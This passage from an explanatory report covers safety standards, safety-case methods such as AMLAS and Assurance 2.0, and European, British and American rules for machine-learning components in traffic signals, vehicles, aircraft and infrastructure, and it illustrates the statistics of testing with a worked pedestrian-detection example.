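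A learned component could still be used in a more critical function. Aviation's existing guidelines for system design allow a level C component to contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, provided an independent partner meets level A. The conventional partner then provides most of the assurance, as the conflict monitor does for traffic lights.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing broader guidance. It asks for evidence that covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, training data that represent actual operations, and monitoring for changes once a system is in service (EASA, 2026). It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked. By that principle, a planning tool such as SMART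 would need more evidence as its users checked its output less.

| Standard or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Numerical target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current | Yes, for each integrity level | Hardware failure rates and development methods |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition current | Only for random hardware failures | The same, for vehicle electronics |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Developer chooses | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |
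| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Developer chooses | Safety case and indicators in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | None of its own | Data, training, tests and a safety argument |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, for information only | None | Describes possible methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | None of its own | Requirements for use with existing standards |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Aviation's existing targets, up to major failures | Control of data, training and testing |
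| EASA's AI guidance | Partly published, partly in consultation | Aviation's existing targets | Data, tests, explanations and human oversight |

Several of these dates have slipped. The aviation committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December as the target. The committee's study of reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. In April 2026, ISO and the IEC were still collecting comments on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples for TS 22440.

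### A safety case for a signal controller

No standard for learned components supplies both a failure rate and a test that would prove it, which leaves much to the developer's argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is facts that people can trust, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

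Suppose a city wants to protect slow pedestrians. At its crossings, traffic waits for a fixed time after the pedestrian signal ends, which is long enough for 999 people in 1,000 to leave the road. The city plans to add a neural network that looks for anyone still on the road, and ordinary code that keeps traffic waiting until the road is clear. It decides that traffic may get a green light while someone is still on the road at most once in every million times a person crosses.

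AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, divides the work into six stages:

1. *Scope.* The engineers work out what the network contributes to safety. Since one pedestrian in 1,000 is slow, the network may miss one slow pedestrian in 1,000.
2. *Requirements.* They turn this into a testable requirement, that the network must detect at least 99.9% of slow pedestrians in its operating domain, which includes rain, darkness and all seasons.
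3. *Data.* They collect images and check that these are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with enough wheelchairs, umbrellas and small children.
4. *Learning.* They train the network and record why they chose its design.
5. *Verification.* A separate team tests it on data that the developers have never used.
6. *Deployment.* They connect the network to the controller, set a longer fixed wait in case the camera fails, and record misses in service.

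By the rule of three, the fifth stage takes 3,000 slow crossings without a miss. The engineers need about 3 million crossings to find that many. With cameras at 50 junctions that each have 2,000 crossings a day, they can finish in 30 days, and they do so in June. The central part of the safety case is then:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Traffic gets a green light with a pedestrian on the crossing at most once in a million crossings |
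| Argument | One pedestrian in 1,000 is slow, and the network misses at most one slow pedestrian in 1,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 slow crossings without a miss, which gives 95% confidence in the network's share |
| Objection | All the tests took place in June, when the sun never shone straight into the cameras |

The objection is enough to defeat the claim. Suppose 2% of the year's crossings happen in low winter sun, and the network misses half of the slow pedestrians in that light. It would miss 1% of slow pedestrians over the year, which is ten times the limit, and could still get a perfect score on every June test.

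The engineers could repeat the tests in December. They could also calculate from the calendar when the sun will line up with each camera, and use the longer fixed wait at those times. The second solution makes drivers wait a few seconds longer, but it does not depend on the network.

Research projects have applied AMLAS and similar methods to real learned systems, including an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts instructions in plain language. They analysed nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and argued that the system rejects dangerous instructions and follows safe ones. The case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in a stated context, the CARLA driving simulator, so the case does not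 support using it on real roads.

### Do safety cases encourage people to find what they expect?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and explain away evidence that it isn't. She preferred that engineers look for ways the system could be dangerous.

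The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors. The safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and a general assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long had weakened the analysis that was supposed to check whether it was.

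*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) answers this kind of criticism. It keeps the safety case but requires the people writing it to search for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might not hold. They investigate each defeater and record how they dealt with it. They may accept the claim only when they are confident that no realistic new information would overturn it.

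Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of its weight is

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Suppose the city's network misses one slow pedestrian in 10,000. It then has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a miss. A network that misses one in 100 all year has less than a one in 10 trillion chance of doing so, so the June tests are overwhelming evidence against that miss rate. But a network that is just as good except in low winter sun also has a 74% chance of getting through the June tests, so they provide no evidence about failures in winter sun.

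Searching for defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might be wrong, answers part of the criticism well because it exposes evidence that would look the same whether or not the system was safe. It doesn't ensure that people will think of every hazard, such as the winter sun. Developers who choose the defeaters themselves may pick ones they can easily dismiss, so the method depends on reviewers who gain nothing from approval. There is also little direct evidence that organisations using it build safer systems.

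### What European and British law demands

Standards are mostly voluntary, although a law, a contract or a court can give them force. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The rules for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

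Before putting a high-risk system into service under the EU AI Act, its provider must manage risks, control the quality of the data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Providers of infrastructure systems can check their own compliance without an outside inspector. After deployment, they must monitor the system and report serious incidents, within two days if one seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and the accuracy to be "appropriate", but gives no figure for either.

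It is also unclear which systems belong in the category. The act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people, which would include the city's pedestrian detector. But its introductory text describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to work, such as water-pressure monitors. A learned controller that only runs the lights is harder to classify, so owners could reasonably disagree about whether the rules apply to them.

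Aircraft, cars and trains are largely outside these requirements because they have their own approval systems. For aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications based on the act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's latest concept paper adds reinforcement learning and operations in which no person may be present. EASA (2026) took comments on the paper until 12 August.

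UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping in cars since 2021 in the countries that apply it, including the EU members, Britain and Japan. It compares the car with a model of a competent, careful driver. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The car must avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided. This test is clear for one kind of event, but it does not limit how often the car may fail in others.

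A broader UN regulation for automated driving went to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June 2026, and the first countries are due to apply it in 2027. It combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports from cars in service. It keeps the comparison with a competent, careful driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must obtain authorisation and remain responsible for how its vehicles drive. Inspectors can investigate incidents, and withholding or falsifying safety information is a crime. Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash in San Francisco shows why a duty to disclose matters. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second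 half of 2027, with smaller passenger pilots before then.

The standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than that of the average driver, but harder to check because nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers.

### What American law demands

In the United States, the FAA approves an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers, but car manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. These standards cover things such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. NHTSA does not need to approve a driverless system before it goes on the road, and its main powers apply afterwards, when it can require crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls. The school-bus case shows the weakness of this approach, since Waymo's cars had already passed stopped buses when the investigation began.

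California also requires a company to get a permit from the DMV to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the utilities commission to charge passengers. The DMV can restrict or suspend its permits, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

Under rules that the DMV revised in 2026, a developer of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing before it moves to the next stage. By the rule of three, driving 50,000 miles without a death supports only the claim that the death rate is at most 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 5,000 times the human rate. The testing can reveal a car that routinely drives badly, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The DMV therefore has to rely on the rest of the application, which includes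 a safety case.

American agencies have so far issued advice on using AI in power stations, waterworks and factories. In December 2025 the cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advise operators to understand the risks, keep people responsible for decisions, test AI before connecting it to live equipment, and keep a way to run the plant without it. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions. Operators don't have to follow this advice unless another rule or contract requires it.

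### Where no rule sets an acceptable rate

| Rule | Legal force | Acceptable rate of severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| US rule for systems on large aircraft | Binding, but the figures are in voluntary guidance | One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure |
| EU AI Act, infrastructure category | Binding from December 2027 | None |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Binding | One death in 10 million hours, as an indication only |
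| UN Regulation 157 | Binding in countries that apply it | None |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Binding, with full effect planned for 2027 | None |
| US federal vehicle law | Binding | None |
| California's permits | Binding | None |
| US-led advice on AI in industrial control | Voluntary | None |

The American aircraft rule requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" but sets no numerical limit. The FAA treats one in a billion as a guideline that supports engineering judgement without replacing it. The rule applies to equipment on board, so it does not cover SMART, which runs on the ground.

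A 2022 European regulation gives a figure for cars of one death in 10 million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in 300 million miles, less than a third of the American rate in 2024. By the rule of three, a company would need 900 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate, more than three times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had gone by June 2026. The regulation allows manufacturers to use another measure if they can show that the risk is reasonable.

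Regulators have some reason to avoid numerical limits. A company that has to meet an untestable failure rate may produce a calculation full of convenient assumptions, and officials may then trust the result more than they should. But words such as "acceptable" let whoever applies them decide how much risk to accept. None of the rules in the table gives a numerical limit for learned systems that control traffic lights, power grids or water supplies. The city in the signal example chose its own limit of one in a million crossings, and another city could lawfully have chosen one in 10,000.
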